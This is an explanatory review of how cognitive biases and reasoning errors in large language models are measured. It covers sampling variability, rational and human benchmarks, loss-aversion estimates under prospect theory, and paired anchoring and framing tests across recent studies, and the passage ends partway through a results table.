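# Biases and reasoning errors in large language models: how they are measured and how much error a use can bear

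## What counts as a bias or a reasoning failure

A large language model is a computer program that produces text. Its developers first train it to predict how existing passages continue, then to answer requests. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and organisations use them to sort applications, summarise documents, give advice and make choices that used to need a person's judgement. Some of the answers are wrong. Often the errors have no consistent direction, but sometimes they all go the same way, and a number of these consistent errors resemble mistakes that psychologists have documented in people since the 1970s. A bias here means a systematic shift in answers caused by something that should not matter, or a systematic departure from a stated standard. Deciding whether an answer is biased therefore requires a standard to compare it with and some idea of how the answer was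 produced.

### How a model produces an answer

A model's input text, called the prompt, consists of the user's question and any instructions, documents and earlier conversation that the application adds. Software splits the prompt into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Anthropic's *Glossary* puts a token at about 3.5 English characters for Claude, the company's family of models. The model computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. The software turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one.

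Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case in which a customer-service system has four possible next tokens, each standing for an action. The scores are 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking a clarifying question and −1.0 for denying the request. The probability of token *i* is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where z_i is the token's score and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much probability goes to tokens below the top one.

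| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate | Ask to clarify | Deny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

In ordinary use, the software chooses at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling. At a temperature of 1, about one customer in fifty would get a denial, even though the prompt is the same each time.

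The same prompt can produce different outputs even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the top-scoring token. Computers round their arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and a commercial server processes many customers' requests together in batches that keep changing. Hydari and Iqbal explain that a prompt's scores can shift slightly depending on its batch. If two tokens are nearly tied, the shift can change which one scores higher, and everything after that point may differ. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports that even when requests were sent one at a time, outputs repeated token for token only while the server's cache of earlier work was off. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that numerical variation matters for tokens with probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 and hardly at all for those near 0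 or 1.

According to Real Python, Anthropic rejects any temperature other than 1.0 on models released after Claude Opus 4.6, so testers cannot set it to zero.

Models also differ in how much they write before they answer. A reasoning model writes intermediate steps first, while a conversational model answers without a long series of steps. OpenAI's documentation gives a range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens per answer. Because these tokens are sampled, two runs may reach the same answer by different steps, or reach different answers.

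The two labels come from *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, in which Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) had 20 models and 360 people choose between gambles. The models fell into two clusters. One included GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other included GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. Models in the same cluster behaved much more alike than models in different clusters. The researchers compared open models that had the same base but different later training, and concluded that training for mathematical reasoning probably caused the split.

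OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra rejects requests to switch reasoning off, and Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists the same restriction for that model. Users of either model can only raise or lower the reasoning effort. Results for conversational models are therefore a poor guide to the strongest systems of late 2026. They may still matter for less capable models, because OpenAI suggests turning reasoning off, where the model allows it, for jobs such as voice, quick look-ups and classification, and organisations use models for classification in bulk.

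### Systematic and random error

Suppose that a repair costs $100 and two models each estimate it five times. Model A gives 88, 113, 95, 109 and 95. Model B gives 108, 109, 107, 108 and 108. Their single estimates are off by about the same amount, $8.80 on average for A and $8 for B. But A's five estimates average exactly $100, while B's average $108. Averaging more runs reduces A's error because it is random, but B's error is systematic, so its average would stay near $108 even after a thousand more runs.

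For an organisation adding up 1,000 such repairs, A's errors would largely cancel, while B would overstate the bill by about $8,000. The one customer who got the $113 estimate would still have a wrong figure. The two errors also need different tests. Running a prompt repeatedly exposes random error, but it would miss B's error because B's estimates vary little. Finding B's error requires knowing the true cost, or changing a detail that should make no difference and checking whether the estimate moves.

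### Two standards for a right answer

A choice under uncertainty can't be checked against a true figure, as an estimate of a repair bill can, so it needs another standard. The usual starting point is expected value, which is calculated by multiplying each possible payoff by its probability and adding the results. A coin toss that pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $0 = $50. Someone who goes by expected value alone will take the toss over a certain $45.

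A rational benchmark is the answer given by a stated rule, such as expected value. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2025) uses two other rules. For beliefs, it uses Bayes' rule, which determines how much new evidence should change a probability. For preferences, it uses expected utility, which is like expected value but measures each outcome by how much it matters to the person choosing rather than by its dollar amount. The human benchmark is what people answer when they get the same question.

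The benchmarks disagree on a pair of questions that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, and that Bini and colleagues put to twelve models. In the first question, you have received $1,000 and must choose between a 50% chance of another $1,000 and a certain $500. Most people take the certain $500. In the second, you have received $2,000 and must choose between a 50% chance of losing $1,000 and a certain loss of $500. Most people gamble. Yet in both questions, the certain option leaves you with $1,500, and the gamble leaves you with $1,000 or $2,000 at even odds.

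Most people play safe the first time and gamble the second, whereas the rational answer is to choose the same way both times. Every option is worth $1,500 on average, so expected value doesn't favor any of them, and people's error is inconsistency. Bini and colleagues score an answer as rational if it is safe both times, human-like if it switches the way most people do, and "other" otherwise. A model that gambles both times therefore counts as "other", which seems harsh, because expected utility permits a consistent taste for risk, even if it is unusual.

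A model can meet a rational benchmark on some questions and a human one on others. Bini and colleagues ran each of sixteen questions 100 times per model. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten questions about beliefs and mostly human-like answers to five of the six about preferences. That model dates from 2024, so the result does not describe current systems. A model can also fall short of both benchmarks. In a study of gambles by Ge and colleagues, people's choices had a correlation of only 0.14 with those of a hypothetical agent that always maximises expected value, partly because the researchers had picked gambles on which people stray from it. The leading reasoning models correlated with that agent at 0.86 or more. The conversational models stayed below 0.5, but they did not match people closely either. The closest match to people, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a correlation of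 0.42 with their choices.

The right benchmark depends on the job. A market researcher who wants a model to stand in for survey respondents needs it to answer as people do, including the switch, but a pension fund that wants advice presumably doesn't.

### Preferences and mistakes

A person who takes the certain $45 over the coin toss gives up $5 of expected value, but has not necessarily made a mistake. If, for example, they value money in proportion to the square root of the amount, so that the first dollars matter more than later ones, the toss is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5 to them and the certain $45 is worth √45, or about 6.7. Caution of this kind is a preference, and the same may be true of loss aversion, the habit of giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Preferences have no bearing on the correct estimate of a probability, which is determined by the evidence and Bayes'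 rule. *Rationality Check!* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) similarly divides its tests into rationality in thinking and rationality in acting.

A low correlation with an expected-value maximiser is therefore weak evidence of error by itself, since it could simply reflect caution. But when a model advises a client, the client's money is at risk, so the advice should reflect the client's tolerance for risk rather than the model's.

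Answers that change with irrelevant details are much harder to excuse. If a model picks a gamble when it is listed first and rejects the same gamble when it is listed second, no attitude to risk can justify both choices. Ge and colleagues measure this consistency using the share of runs in which a model picks an option. They find the gap between the highest and lowest share as the order changes, average the gaps and subtract the result from 1. A model that picks a gamble in 80% of runs when it comes first and 50% when it comes second has a gap of 0.3 and a consistency of 0.7 on that pair. Order and gain or loss wording had almost no effect on the reasoning models. Both affected the conversational models, and wording swayed them considerably more than it did the human participants.

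This kind of test is practical because it works without agreement on the right answer. Its weakness is that a change in wording that seems irrelevant may carry information, as it can in ordinary conversation. For example, a surgeon who talks of survival rates rather than death rates may be hinting at a recommendation. The tester therefore has to make sure that the two versions state the same facts.

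Bias here means systematic errors in judgement. Discrimination between social groups is a separate question, although the methods for studying the two overlap. Bini and colleagues cite work by Bowen and others that found strong racial biases when models assessed mortgage applications. A test for discrimination changes the applicant's race while holding the finances fixed, and its standard comes from law and fairness. A model that overestimated every applicant's income by the same proportion would show poor judgement but could still treat all groups alike.

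### A classification of failures

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys a wider range of failures than biased choices. It defines a reasoning failure as a response that diverges significantly from "expected logical coherence, contextual relevance, or factual correctness", and sorts failures by the type of reasoning involved. Informal reasoning is intuitive judgement about everyday and social matters. Formal reasoning follows explicit rules, as in logic, arithmetic and code. Embodied reasoning concerns objects and space in the physical world.

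The survey crosses these types with three kinds of failure. Fundamental failures come from the way models are built and trained, and affect many kinds of tasks. Domain limitations are shortcomings in a particular field where people would expect competence. A lack of robustness means performance looks adequate but drops when someone makes a trivial change to the task. The survey's examples fit into this grid roughly as follows.

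| | Fundamental failure | Domain limitation | Lack of robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal | Cognitive biases such as anchoring; weak working memory | Working out what another person believes | Moral judgements that change when the question is reworded |
| Formal | Miscounting; errors in multiplying long numbers | Word problems in mathematics | Scores that fall when answer options change places |
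| Embodied | Poor grasp of the size, weight or softness of objects | Applying physical laws in scientific problems | Missing oddities or miscounting objects in pictures |

The grid's categories overlap. Song and colleagues classify cognitive biases as fundamental failures but add that they also show up as a lack of robustness. Calling a failure "fundamental" is also a claim about its cause, and the evidence from gambles gives some reason to doubt that claim. If training in mathematics nearly removes the effects of order and wording, those effects were common in one generation of models but are not a permanent part of the technology. The grid is more useful as a checklist of what to test than as an explanation of causes.

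### Scores, error rates and limits

Benchmark scores, error rates and acceptable error rates are easy to confuse. A benchmark score is the share of questions that a model gets right on a fixed test. An error rate is the share of outputs that fail a stated standard, on a stated population of inputs, such as the letters that an insurer receives in a year. The acceptable error rate is the highest rate at which an organisation will use the system for a given purpose. Suppose a model scores 92% on a public reasoning test. The insurer's staff check its summaries of claims letters and find that 5 in 100 misstate the claim, which is above the insurer's limit of 2 in 100. The insurer could not have calculated this error rate from the benchmark score, because the letters are not the test questions and misstating a claim is a different error from getting a multiple-choice question wrong.

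Even as a measure of the model, a benchmark score is less reliable than it looks. Song and colleagues describe tests on which models did well until researchers reordered the options or changed the names in a story, without changing the logic. The software that runs the model also affects scores. *Same Request, Different Answer* cites a study in which changing only that software moved scores by up to 16.6 points. Measuring the error rate on the insurer's own letters, with the insurer's own set-up, avoids much of this, though one run per letter is often too few. Hydari and Iqbal recommend recording success rates and the variation between runs wherever a system's behaviour can vary.

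The insurer has to set the acceptable error rate by asking what a misstated claim costs, who bears the cost and how often staff would catch the mistake in time. This rate does not come from a test. A better model might bring the measured error rate below 5, but the acceptable rate would stay at 2 until one of those answers changed.

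## Loss aversion and choices under risk

Economists and psychologists often describe choices such as the one between the coin toss and the certain $45 with prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979. The theory keeps the arithmetic of expected value but replaces payoffs with subjective values and probabilities with subjective weights. Its loss-aversion coefficient, λ (lambda), is how many times as much a loss weighs as an equal gain, so a λ of 1 means no loss aversion. Most claims that a language model is or isn't loss averse depend on an estimate of λ, which is harder to estimate precisely than it seems.

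### Prospect theory

Prospect theory counts each outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, usually what the person has now. The value of an outcome x is

v(x) = x^α if x is a gain

v(x) = −λ(−x)^α if x is a loss

The exponent α sets how quickly extra dollars lose their effect. When α is 1, every dollar counts the same. When α is below 1, the second $100 matters less than the first, for losses as well as gains. This makes a person cautious about gains but willing to gamble to avoid a loss. The theory uses this to explain why most people play safe when they have received $1,000 and gamble when they have received $2,000.

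*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) uses Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates of 0.88 for α and 2.25 for λ as the standard human values. At those values, a $100 gain is worth about 57.5 and a $100 loss about −129.5, so a coin toss between them is unattractive. The gain would have to rise to about $251 for the toss to be worth taking.

A second function turns each probability p into a weight:

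w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

If γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. Below 1, small probabilities get too much weight and large ones too little. At 0.79, a value Ge and colleagues fitted to their human participants, a 10% chance counts as about 15% and a 90% chance as about 83%. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) pooled 812 human estimates from 166 papers, and the averages fit the theory's claim of diminishing sensitivity to both outcomes and probabilities.

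People and models do not always repeat their choices, so researchers add a rule for the probability of choosing option A over option B:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−μ(V_A − V_B)))

V_A and V_B are the options' total values, and μ measures decisiveness. At μ = 0 the choice is random, and at a very high μ the chooser always takes the option with the higher value.

### Estimating λ from a list of gambles

The simplest way to estimate λ is to offer a list of coin tosses with the same prize and different losses, and to record which ones the chooser accepts. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) used a $6 prize and losses from $2 upwards. Because the odds are even, the two probability weights are equal and cancel out. The method also sets α to 1, which is reasonable for such small sums. A toss is then worth taking if λ is less than 6 divided by the loss.

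| Loss, against a $6 gain | The toss is worth taking if λ is below |
|---|---|
| $2 | 3.00 |
| $3 | 2.00 |
| $4 | 1.50 |
| $5 | 1.20 |
| $6 | 1.00 |
| $7 | 0.86 |

Suppose that a model accepts the toss with the $4 loss and rejects the one with the $5 loss. Its λ must lie between 1.2 and 1.5, and Yechiam and Tarabeih take the midpoint:

λ = (6/5 + 6/4) / 2 = 1.35

The list is coarse, so a score slightly above or below 1 is little evidence of any attitude to losses. A chooser that cares only about expected value accepts the $5 loss, rejects the $7 loss and has no reason to prefer either answer at $6, where the toss is worth nothing on average. Rejecting the $6 toss gives a score of (6/6 + 6/5) / 2 = 1.10, and accepting it gives (6/7 + 6/6) / 2 = 0.93.

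The result also depends on the scoring rule. Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, divided the prize by the smallest rejected loss alone, which would change the 1.35 to 1.2.

### What else can look like loss aversion

Ordinary risk aversion can produce the same answers. Suppose a person has $10, values money in proportion to its square root and gives losses no extra weight. Keeping the $10 is worth √10, or 3.16. The toss with the $4 loss leaves them with $16 or $6, worth 3.22 on average, so they accept it. The toss with the $5 loss leaves them with $16 or $5, worth 3.12 on average, so they reject it. Their score is 1.35, although their true λ is 1.

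Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *Looming Large or Seeming Small?* that a single choice cannot separate loss aversion from this kind of curvature. The usual remedy is to measure the curvature separately by adding gambles that involve only gains, and to estimate λ from mixed gambles, in which the chooser might win or lose.

Random answers can also look like loss aversion if the list is lopsided. Zeif and Yechiam examined an earlier study's list with a $100 prize and losses of $10, $25, $50 and $100. No loss exceeds the prize, so almost any pattern of rejections yields a λ above 1. They calculate that a person answering at random would have an average λ of 3.47. The order of the losses also affects λ. When 400 people went through a list of $6 tosses, the mean λ was 1.59 if the losses grew steadily and 1.32 if they came in random order.

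Gambles that involve only gains or only losses can't identify λ. It doesn't enter the calculation for gains, and for losses it multiplies the value of both options, so the choice depends only on the product of λ and μ. A chooser with a λ of 2 and a μ of 1 behaves like one with a λ of 1 and a μ of 2. If researchers fit a single μ to both kinds of gamble, the fitted λ measures how consistent the chooser is about losses compared with gains. The $1,000 and $2,000 questions that Bini and colleagues used have this limitation, since one offers only gains and the other only losses.

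### Three pairs of gambles

Ge and colleagues' comparison of models and people has the same limitation. They built all their questions from three pairs of gambles, and their results are better evidence about expected value than about losses.

| Option A | Option B | Expected values |
|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33.00 and 32.64 |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 and 3,500 |
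| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 and 0.80 |

Each pair also appeared with losses in place of gains, which switches which option has the better expected value. The prompt either stated the odds or gave a history of 20 or 100 past payoffs for each option, from which the model had to work out how good the option was. The researchers also varied the order of the options and whether they asked for an explanation, which made 324 questions per model, and ran each question ten times. The correlations with an expected-value maximiser, 0.86 to 1 for the leading reasoning models and below 0.5 for the conversational ones, are based on all of these answers combined.

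Replacing the stated odds with histories of payoffs moved every leading model away from expected value and towards the human answers. The shift was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro and very large for the conversational models. The smaller open reasoning models, which had done well with stated odds, also shifted a lot. People, by contrast, came closer to expected value when they saw histories. Some of the difficulty is statistical, because 20 draws from a gamble that pays out a tenth of the time will contain no payout in about 12% of cases. The leading conversational models came closer to expected value with 100 payoffs than with 20. The shift matters in practice because organisations usually have records of past outcomes rather than exact odds.

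Asking for an explanation also changed the models' choices. Most models chose closer to expected value when asked for a one-sentence justification than when asked for none, but asking for a mathematical justification often undid part of the gain. Claude Haiku 4.5 was an exception and came closest to expected value with no explanation. The requests had little effect on more than half of the reasoning models. An organisation that tests a model without explanations and then switches them on for customers may therefore deploy a system that makes different choices from the one it tested.

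Ge and colleagues also fitted prospect theory to the answers, and the results illustrate the problem with λ. In the standard version, λ was 66 for people, 0.57 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 1,000, the highest value the researchers allowed, for both GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1. They therefore prefer a version without λ, with separate decisiveness parameters for gains and losses, and suggest the ratio of the two as a stand-in for loss aversion. The ratio is a poor stand-in, because people's decisiveness was 96 for gains and 0.01 for losses, which would make them almost indifferent to losses. More likely, their choices about losses looked close to random under the formula.

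The other parameters are no more reliable. The same human answers give an α of 0.87 in one version of the formula and 0.04 in the other. For GPT-5.1, the preferred version gives an α of 0.87, which is outside the paper's own 95% interval of 1.28 to 1.35, presumably because very different parameter values fit such a small number of choices equally well. Ge and colleagues advise against treating the parameters as precise estimates.

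Three pairs of options are enough to show that some models keep to their choices when the order or wording changes and others don't, because that comparison needs only two versions of the same question. They can also show that the two groups of models differ on identical material. But they are too few to establish how a model handles risk in general, and the correlations depend heavily on which pairs the researchers picked. The options in the first pair differ by about 1% in expected value, so a sensible person might not care which one they get, although an agent that maximises expected value would always take the better one.

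### Mixed gambles

Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Making Behavior Evaluation Framework for LLMs under Uncertain Context*, used mixed gambles to test three models that are now well out of date. They ran each model 300 times through lists of paired gambles and asked for the row at which it would switch from one option to the other. The mean loss-aversion coefficient (λ) was 1.48 for GPT-4 Turbo, 2.33 for Gemini 1.0 Pro and 6.32 for Claude 3 Opus, compared with 3.47 in a human sample (standard deviation 3.92). They concluded that models were generally loss averse, as people are, but to very different degrees.

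The mean λ of 6.32 for Claude 3 Opus is less alarming than it looks. Only seven rows involved losses, and they were so far apart that, for a chooser with an α of 1, switching at the last permitted row is compatible with any λ between 4.8 and 14.5. The prompt also ruled out taking the same option throughout, so the model had to switch somewhere. Nor did the test measure a fixed trait of the model, since its mean λ fell to 2.60 when Jia and colleagues told it to imagine a person of a particular age, sex, education, marital status and home area.

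In June 2026, Marks and Vollberg tested nine models on a larger set of choices, with stakes between £0.20 and £12. A third of the gambles were mixed, a third offered only gains and a third only losses, so they could estimate curvature and loss aversion (λ) together. λ ranged from 0.88 to 1.59. For the two models they studied most closely, it was 1.005 to 1.04 (GPT-5 Nano) and 1.07 to 1.28 (Kimi K2.5), depending on how they presented the gambles.

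Most of the nine models followed expected value. Kimi K2.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 Nano accepted at least 94% of the gambles with a higher expected value than the certain amount, and at most 10% of those with a lower one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was less reliable, accepting 83.5% and 10.8%. GPT-4o mini accepted 53.6% of the gambles that were worth less than the certain amount. Llama 4 Maverick seldom gambled, whether the gamble was worth more or less. When the gamble and the certain amount had the same expected value, most models took the certain amount, which shows mild caution rather than loss aversion.

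λ is hard to estimate precisely when a model follows expected value almost perfectly. Each choice shows only whether λ is above or below the value at which the model would be indifferent to that gamble, so a range of values fits equally well. Marks and Vollberg therefore do not interpret λ when the fitted formula predicts at least 98% of choices. In a second task, about buying stocks before a news event, only one of their six sets of choices varied enough for λ to be interpreted, and it gave a λ of 1.007.

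Other recent studies also find little sign of human-like loss aversion. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), the reasoning versions of Qwen3 had a λ of about 1 on mixed gambles. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) reports that all seven of its models leaned in the opposite direction to people, although the size of this tendency varied across its five questions.

The answer also depends on whether the question is about choices or feelings. Marks and Vollberg asked the same nine models to rate how winning or losing various sums would feel, from −50 to +50, one sum at a time. Eight gave gains clearly stronger ratings than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash put gains of £6 or more at the top of the scale and losses of the same size only about halfway down. When all the sums were in a single prompt, the difference disappeared for GPT-5 Nano and reversed for Kimi K2.5. A market researcher who used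 models in place of customers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about losses by changing the layout of a questionnaire.

### How loss averse people are

Marks and Vollberg call their models' loss aversion weak compared with people's, for which they cite the 1992 estimate of 2.25 and a more recent average of 1.96. The more recent figure is from *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* by Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), which combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and put the true mean between 1.82 and 2.10 with 95% probability. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) lists lower figures from other reviews, including 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the method, for consumers' brand choices, and 1.31 in a review by Walasek, Mullett and Stewart of 17 studies of financial gambles. Yechiam and Zeif reanalysed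 the data of Brown and colleagues in 2025 and, as Yechiam and Tarabeih report, found a mean of only 1.07, not significantly different from 1, in studies whose gains and losses were equal in size and came in no particular order.

The argument for the low estimate of λ is that lopsided lists of bets inflate it. Zeif and Yechiam found that only 22.8% of people accepted an even chance of winning or losing $6 when the list contained mostly smaller losses. With losses of $4 to $8 in random order, 50.7% accepted it, and the mean λ fell to 0.92. On balanced lists, the mean also rose with the stakes, to 1.16 when losses averaged $40 and to 1.54 for amounts around $100.

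Balanced lists can also bias λ. Zeif and Yechiam argue that some people settle on the middle of whatever list they see. This inflates λ on a lopsided list but would pull it towards 1 on a balanced one, so the same habit may have made the 1.96 estimate too high and the 1.07 estimate too low.

Measured loss aversion also depends on the sample. Chapman and colleagues offered people a coin toss that either won $10 or lost $12, a losing bet on average. In a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, 60% took it, compared with 28% of students at the University of Pittsburgh. Across three representative surveys, about half of the respondents had a λ below 1. Most earlier evidence of loss aversion came from laboratory studies, usually of students. Colin Camerer co-wrote both this paper and the meta-analysis that estimated λ at 1.96, so the conflicting results do not come from entirely separate groups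 of researchers.

Whether a model's loss aversion is "human-like" depends on the human estimate used for comparison. A model with a λ of 1.3 is much less loss averse than people if the human figure is 1.96, but more loss averse if it is 1.07. The stakes need to match as well. The models that Marks and Vollberg tested were choosing over a few pounds, and people may also have a λ of about 1 at such stakes. Even a model that matches the human average may not resemble the population. If half of the population leans one way and half the other, a model that gives the average answer every time does not reproduce that spread.

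### Copying the people in the prompt

Yechiam and Tarabeih used this dispute as material for an experiment on whether a model would become more loss averse after reading that people are loss averse, even if the text presented this as a bias. They tested GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, two conversational models from 2024, in 100 separate sessions for each version of the prompt.

In one experiment, the model read about an invented study of the $6 coin tosses, with either 10,583 or 43 participants, and then made its own choices on the same tosses. In the loss-averse version of the study, most participants had rejected every toss with a loss of $4 or more. In the gain-seeking version, most had accepted every toss with a loss of $6 or less.

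Another experiment gave the models the title and abstract of a real meta-analysis (by Brown and colleagues, by Walasek and colleagues, or the reanalysis by Yechiam and Zeif). GPT-4o also received the full papers, which were too long for Qwen to handle well.

| Text in the prompt | GPT-4o's λ | Qwen2.5's λ |
|---|---|---|
| Loss-averse people, large sample | 1.26 | 1.74 |
| Loss-averse people, small sample | 1.22 | 1.74 |
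| Gain-seeking people, large sample | 1.07 | 0.94 |
| Gain-seeking people, small sample | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| Abstract reporting a mean λ of 1.96 | 1.79 | 1.17 |
| Abstract reporting a mean λ of 1.07 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Full paper reporting 1.96 | 1.52 | Not tested |
| Full paper reporting 1.07 | 1.08 | Not tested |

Both models chose more like the people described in the texts they were given. In the invented study, Qwen's scores nearly matched the 1.75 and 0.93 that a chooser would get by copying the majority on every toss. GPT-4o followed the majority less closely. The size of the sample made no significant difference, although 43 people are much weaker evidence than 10,583. With the real papers, λ rose with the loss aversion reported in the text, and the abstract by Walasek and colleagues led to results between the other two. Without any text, GPT-4o had a λ of 1.09, about what a chooser with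 no loss aversion gets by turning down an even bet.

One weakness of the results for the real papers is that the prompt told the model to answer using only the information provided, while the comparison sessions without a paper had no such instruction. When that information describes typical human choices, the instruction could reasonably be read as a request to answer as those people would. The model may therefore have been following the instruction rather than failing to understand what a bias is.

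That objection is weaker against the invented study and against two other experiments, which used made-up currencies. In the currency experiments, each model was told that "Tenits" and "Tanas" were worth exactly the same but that people had preferred, say, 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The model then chose between a lottery that paid 10 units of one currency or the other and a certain sum in a single currency. When the certain sum was also 10 units, the model took it only if it was in the popular currency in 37.5% of sessions. When the certain sum was 5 units, so that taking it halved the payoff, the model still showed this pattern in 17% of sessions.

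In the second version, people had instead preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. This preference is not evidence that they like either currency more, since anyone would rather have 12 than 11 equally valuable coins. The effect was about as strong as before, and in every session GPT-4o inferred in its written answers that people liked the currency of the larger pile.

Presentation again made a difference. When GPT-4o answered all the coin tosses at once instead of one after another, the two descriptions of human behaviour led to different choices only where the gain and loss were equal, so copying the described behaviour did not lower the expected payoff. Yechiam and Tarabeih did not test reasoning models, which might be harder to sway. But many applications add documents to the prompt, and with models like these two, retrieving an article that warns investors against loss aversion could make an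 investment assistant more loss averse.

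## Anchoring, framing and mistaken beliefs

A gamble with stated odds has an expected value, so researchers can check a choice by calculation. Many judgements that organisations might want from a model cannot be checked this way, such as what share of a marketing budget to spend on social media. Researchers can still test these judgements by changing a detail that should make no difference and seeing whether the answer changes. This can reveal anchoring, where an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it, and the framing effect, where different wording of the same facts leads to a different choice. Beliefs about probabilities are easier to mark because Bayes' rule gives a correct answer.

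### The paired test

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) gives a typical example. The control prompt asks the model to imagine being a marketing manager at a telecommunications company who must allocate a budget for promoting a new service on social media. The model picks one of eleven options, from 0% to 100%. The treatment prompt is identical except that it first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%. The 87 is a random number, so it should not affect the answer. The model receives the two prompts separately, and the difference between its answers measures the bias.

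In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Obada Kraishan scores that difference as

s = k(μ_T − μ_C) / (n − 1)

where μ_T is the average option number that the model chose over repeated runs of the treatment prompt, μ_C is the same average for the control prompt, and n is the number of options. Dividing by n − 1, the largest possible shift, keeps the score between −1 and 1. The direction parameter k is either 1 or −1, and its job is to make s positive whenever the answer moves the way the bias predicts for people.

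Suppose that a model's average choice is option 5 (40% of the budget) without the anchor and option 6.6 (56%) with it. A high anchor should raise the answer, so k is 1 and

s = 1 × (6.6 − 5) / (11 − 1) = 0.16

The anchor has moved the budget by 16 percentage points.

The sign of s shows whether the model moved in the human direction, and the size shows how far it moved. If a model scores 0.3 in one scenario and −0.3 in another, its average score is 0, although the irrelevant detail changed both answers considerably. Averaging the sizes gives 0.3, but this leaves out the direction and counts random variation as bias. Malberg and colleagues, who use a similar score, included a program that picked options at random. Its average score was 0, as it should be, but the average size of its scores was 0.54, higher than for any of the 20 language models (0.32 to 0.41). Running each prompt several times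 and averaging the answers first, as Kraishan does, reduces this problem.

The extra detail also has to be irrelevant. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, a wheel of fortune produced the anchor, so people could see that the number meant nothing. The marketing manager has no such sign that the 87% is meaningless, so part of the measured shift could come from sensibly reading it as a hint.

### Two large test sets

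Malberg and colleagues built 30,000 of these pairs, five for each combination of 30 biases and 200 management scenarios. They wrote a template for each bias and had GPT-4o fill in the details. They checked 300 pairs by hand and found flaws in three. They then tested 20 models released in 2024. Most of the average scores showed bias in the same direction as in humans, including 0.41 for framing, 0.39 for anchoring and 0.33 for loss aversion. Neither a model's size nor its general ability clearly predicted how biased it was.

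The size of these scores is hard to interpret. In its simplest form, the score divides the difference between the two answers by the larger answer, not by the length of the scale. A one-step shift therefore scores 0.5 between options 1 and 2 but 0.14 between options 6 and 7. Kraishan's formula gives both shifts 0.17 on a seven-point scale.

The loss-aversion questions can also make a model that follows expected value look loss averse. They offer a choice between a sure gain and a gamble with even chances of winning a multiple of that gain or losing an amount equal to it. Malberg and colleagues require the multiple to be above 2 and describe the gamble as more profitable on average, but that is only true when the multiple is above 3. With a sure gain of $100 and a multiple of 2.5, the gamble is worth 0.5 × $250 − 0.5 × $100 = $75 on average, so a model that follows expected value would take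 the $100.

Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) used no control prompt in *The Bias is in the Details*. They worked with psychologists to write 220 scenarios for eight biases, produced 25 versions of each, and varied how much detail the prompt gave. They classified each of 2.8 million answers from 45 models as biased, unbiased or unrelated. The share of biased answers ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model.

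These percentages show how often a model gave the answer a biased person would give, but the bias may not have caused every such answer. One example mentions that 130,000 people travelled on Florida's interstates and then asks how many people live in Florida. An answer in the hundreds of thousands counts as anchored. A model without a good estimate of Florida's population might have guessed low anyway, and only a control prompt could reveal that. As the prompts became more detailed, biased answers fell from 28% to 13% for availability bias (judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind) but rose from 33% to 46% for overattribution (blaming someone's character for behavior that circumstances might explain).

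### Six biases in newer models

Kraishan applied the paired test to seven newer models, using 30 scenarios from Malberg and colleagues' set, five for each of six biases. The models were reasoning and conversational versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3, plus GPT-5.1, which Kraishan ran with reasoning on and off. Kraishan ran each prompt ten times at each setting, for 12,350 calls in all.

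| Bias | What differs in the treatment prompt | Mean score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | It first asks about a given number | 0.163 | 0.111 to 0.215 |
| Framing | It gives the opposite measure, such as a failure rate instead of a success rate | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 |
| Escalation of commitment | Someone else made the earlier decision | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 |
| Confirmation bias | The model has already decided | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 |
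| Loss aversion | The sure gain and the gamble change places | −0.586 | −0.914 to 0.031 |
| Availability | It adds a recent example of the outcome | −0.035 | −0.068 to 0.005 |

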